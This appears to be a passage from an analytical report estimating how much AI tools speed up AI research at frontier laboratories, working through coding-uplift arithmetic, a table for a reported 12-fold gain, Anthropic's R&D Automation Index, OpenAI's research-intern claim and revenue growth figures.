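The result hardly changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would move most of their time to other work. AI would then have to make coding 23 times as fast per hour to produce eight times as much code, and total output would rise 2.75-fold. If they are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding. AI would then only have to make coding 4.8 times as fast per hour to produce the same amount of code, and total output would rise 2.9-fold.

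Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure, which measures the amount of code, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's early trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 after correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, though his central estimate is about 2.5. Researchers may also produce code of little value because it has become easy or fun to write.

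Research speeds up by less than researcher productivity does, because experiments still need chips. With Greenblatt's exponents, a productivity uplift of 2.8 makes research 2.8^0.55, or 1.8, times as fast if experiment compute stays on its earlier trend. Doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5.

The same steps apply to the 12-fold figure. If it describes only coding output, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. The table also covers the case where the figure describes all of a researcher's work. Its values for total progress again assume that half of the earlier rate came from training compute and that this half has not sped up.

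| What the 12× describes | Researcher's output | Software progress | Total progress | Total if experiment compute grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 3.5× | 2.0× | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| All research work | 12× | 3.9× | 2.5× | 6.5× |

Three of the four results for total progress fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Staff could therefore be honestly reporting a 12-fold gain in their own work while the company's total progress only doubles. The fourth result, which combines the literal reading with a matching increase in experiments, is clearly too high. The agreement with METR's range doesn't confirm any of the numbers, since the exponents and the share of time spent coding are both guesses.

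### Other measures from the laboratories

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, based on a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude led this work from start to finish under human supervision. The share was over 90% when work in which AI collaborated with people was included.

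The index measures who does the work and is only weak evidence of how fast it gets done. If an index of 26% meant that 26% of researchers' time was freed, they could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. With Greenblatt's exponents, research would then speed up by only 18%. This is consistent with what staff told METR, that most of the gain so far comes from assistance. A high automation index can therefore accompany a modest speedup, especially if AI leads the easier work.

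Anthropic also tests how much faster each new model can make some training code run. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, which notes that the company's figures are self-reported and unaudited. A program can check the result in minutes, so the test favours the kind of work AI does best. Expert engineers have spent years working on a company's real training code, which probably leaves much less room for improvement. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, so they will be less useful for tracking the next models.

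OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

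The writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which fits poorly with a general acceleration. The flat results and an acceleration could both be real if AI is getting better at tasks with clear instructions but improving little on messier ones. METR's finding is similarly limited to well-specified tasks, and to one company. Epoch AI's index for the whole field, which tracks only public models, has also risen at a fairly steady rate.

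Revenue growth has also accelerated in total, though not at the individual companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

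Better data on compute would do more than any of these measures to settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories disclose how they allocate compute. If monthly figures showed that experiment compute had grown no faster since October 2025 than before, nearly all of METR's 80% would be AI's direct effect. If experiment compute had grown about twice as fast as researchers' productivity could explain, compute would account for an even larger share than Tadepalli attributes to it.
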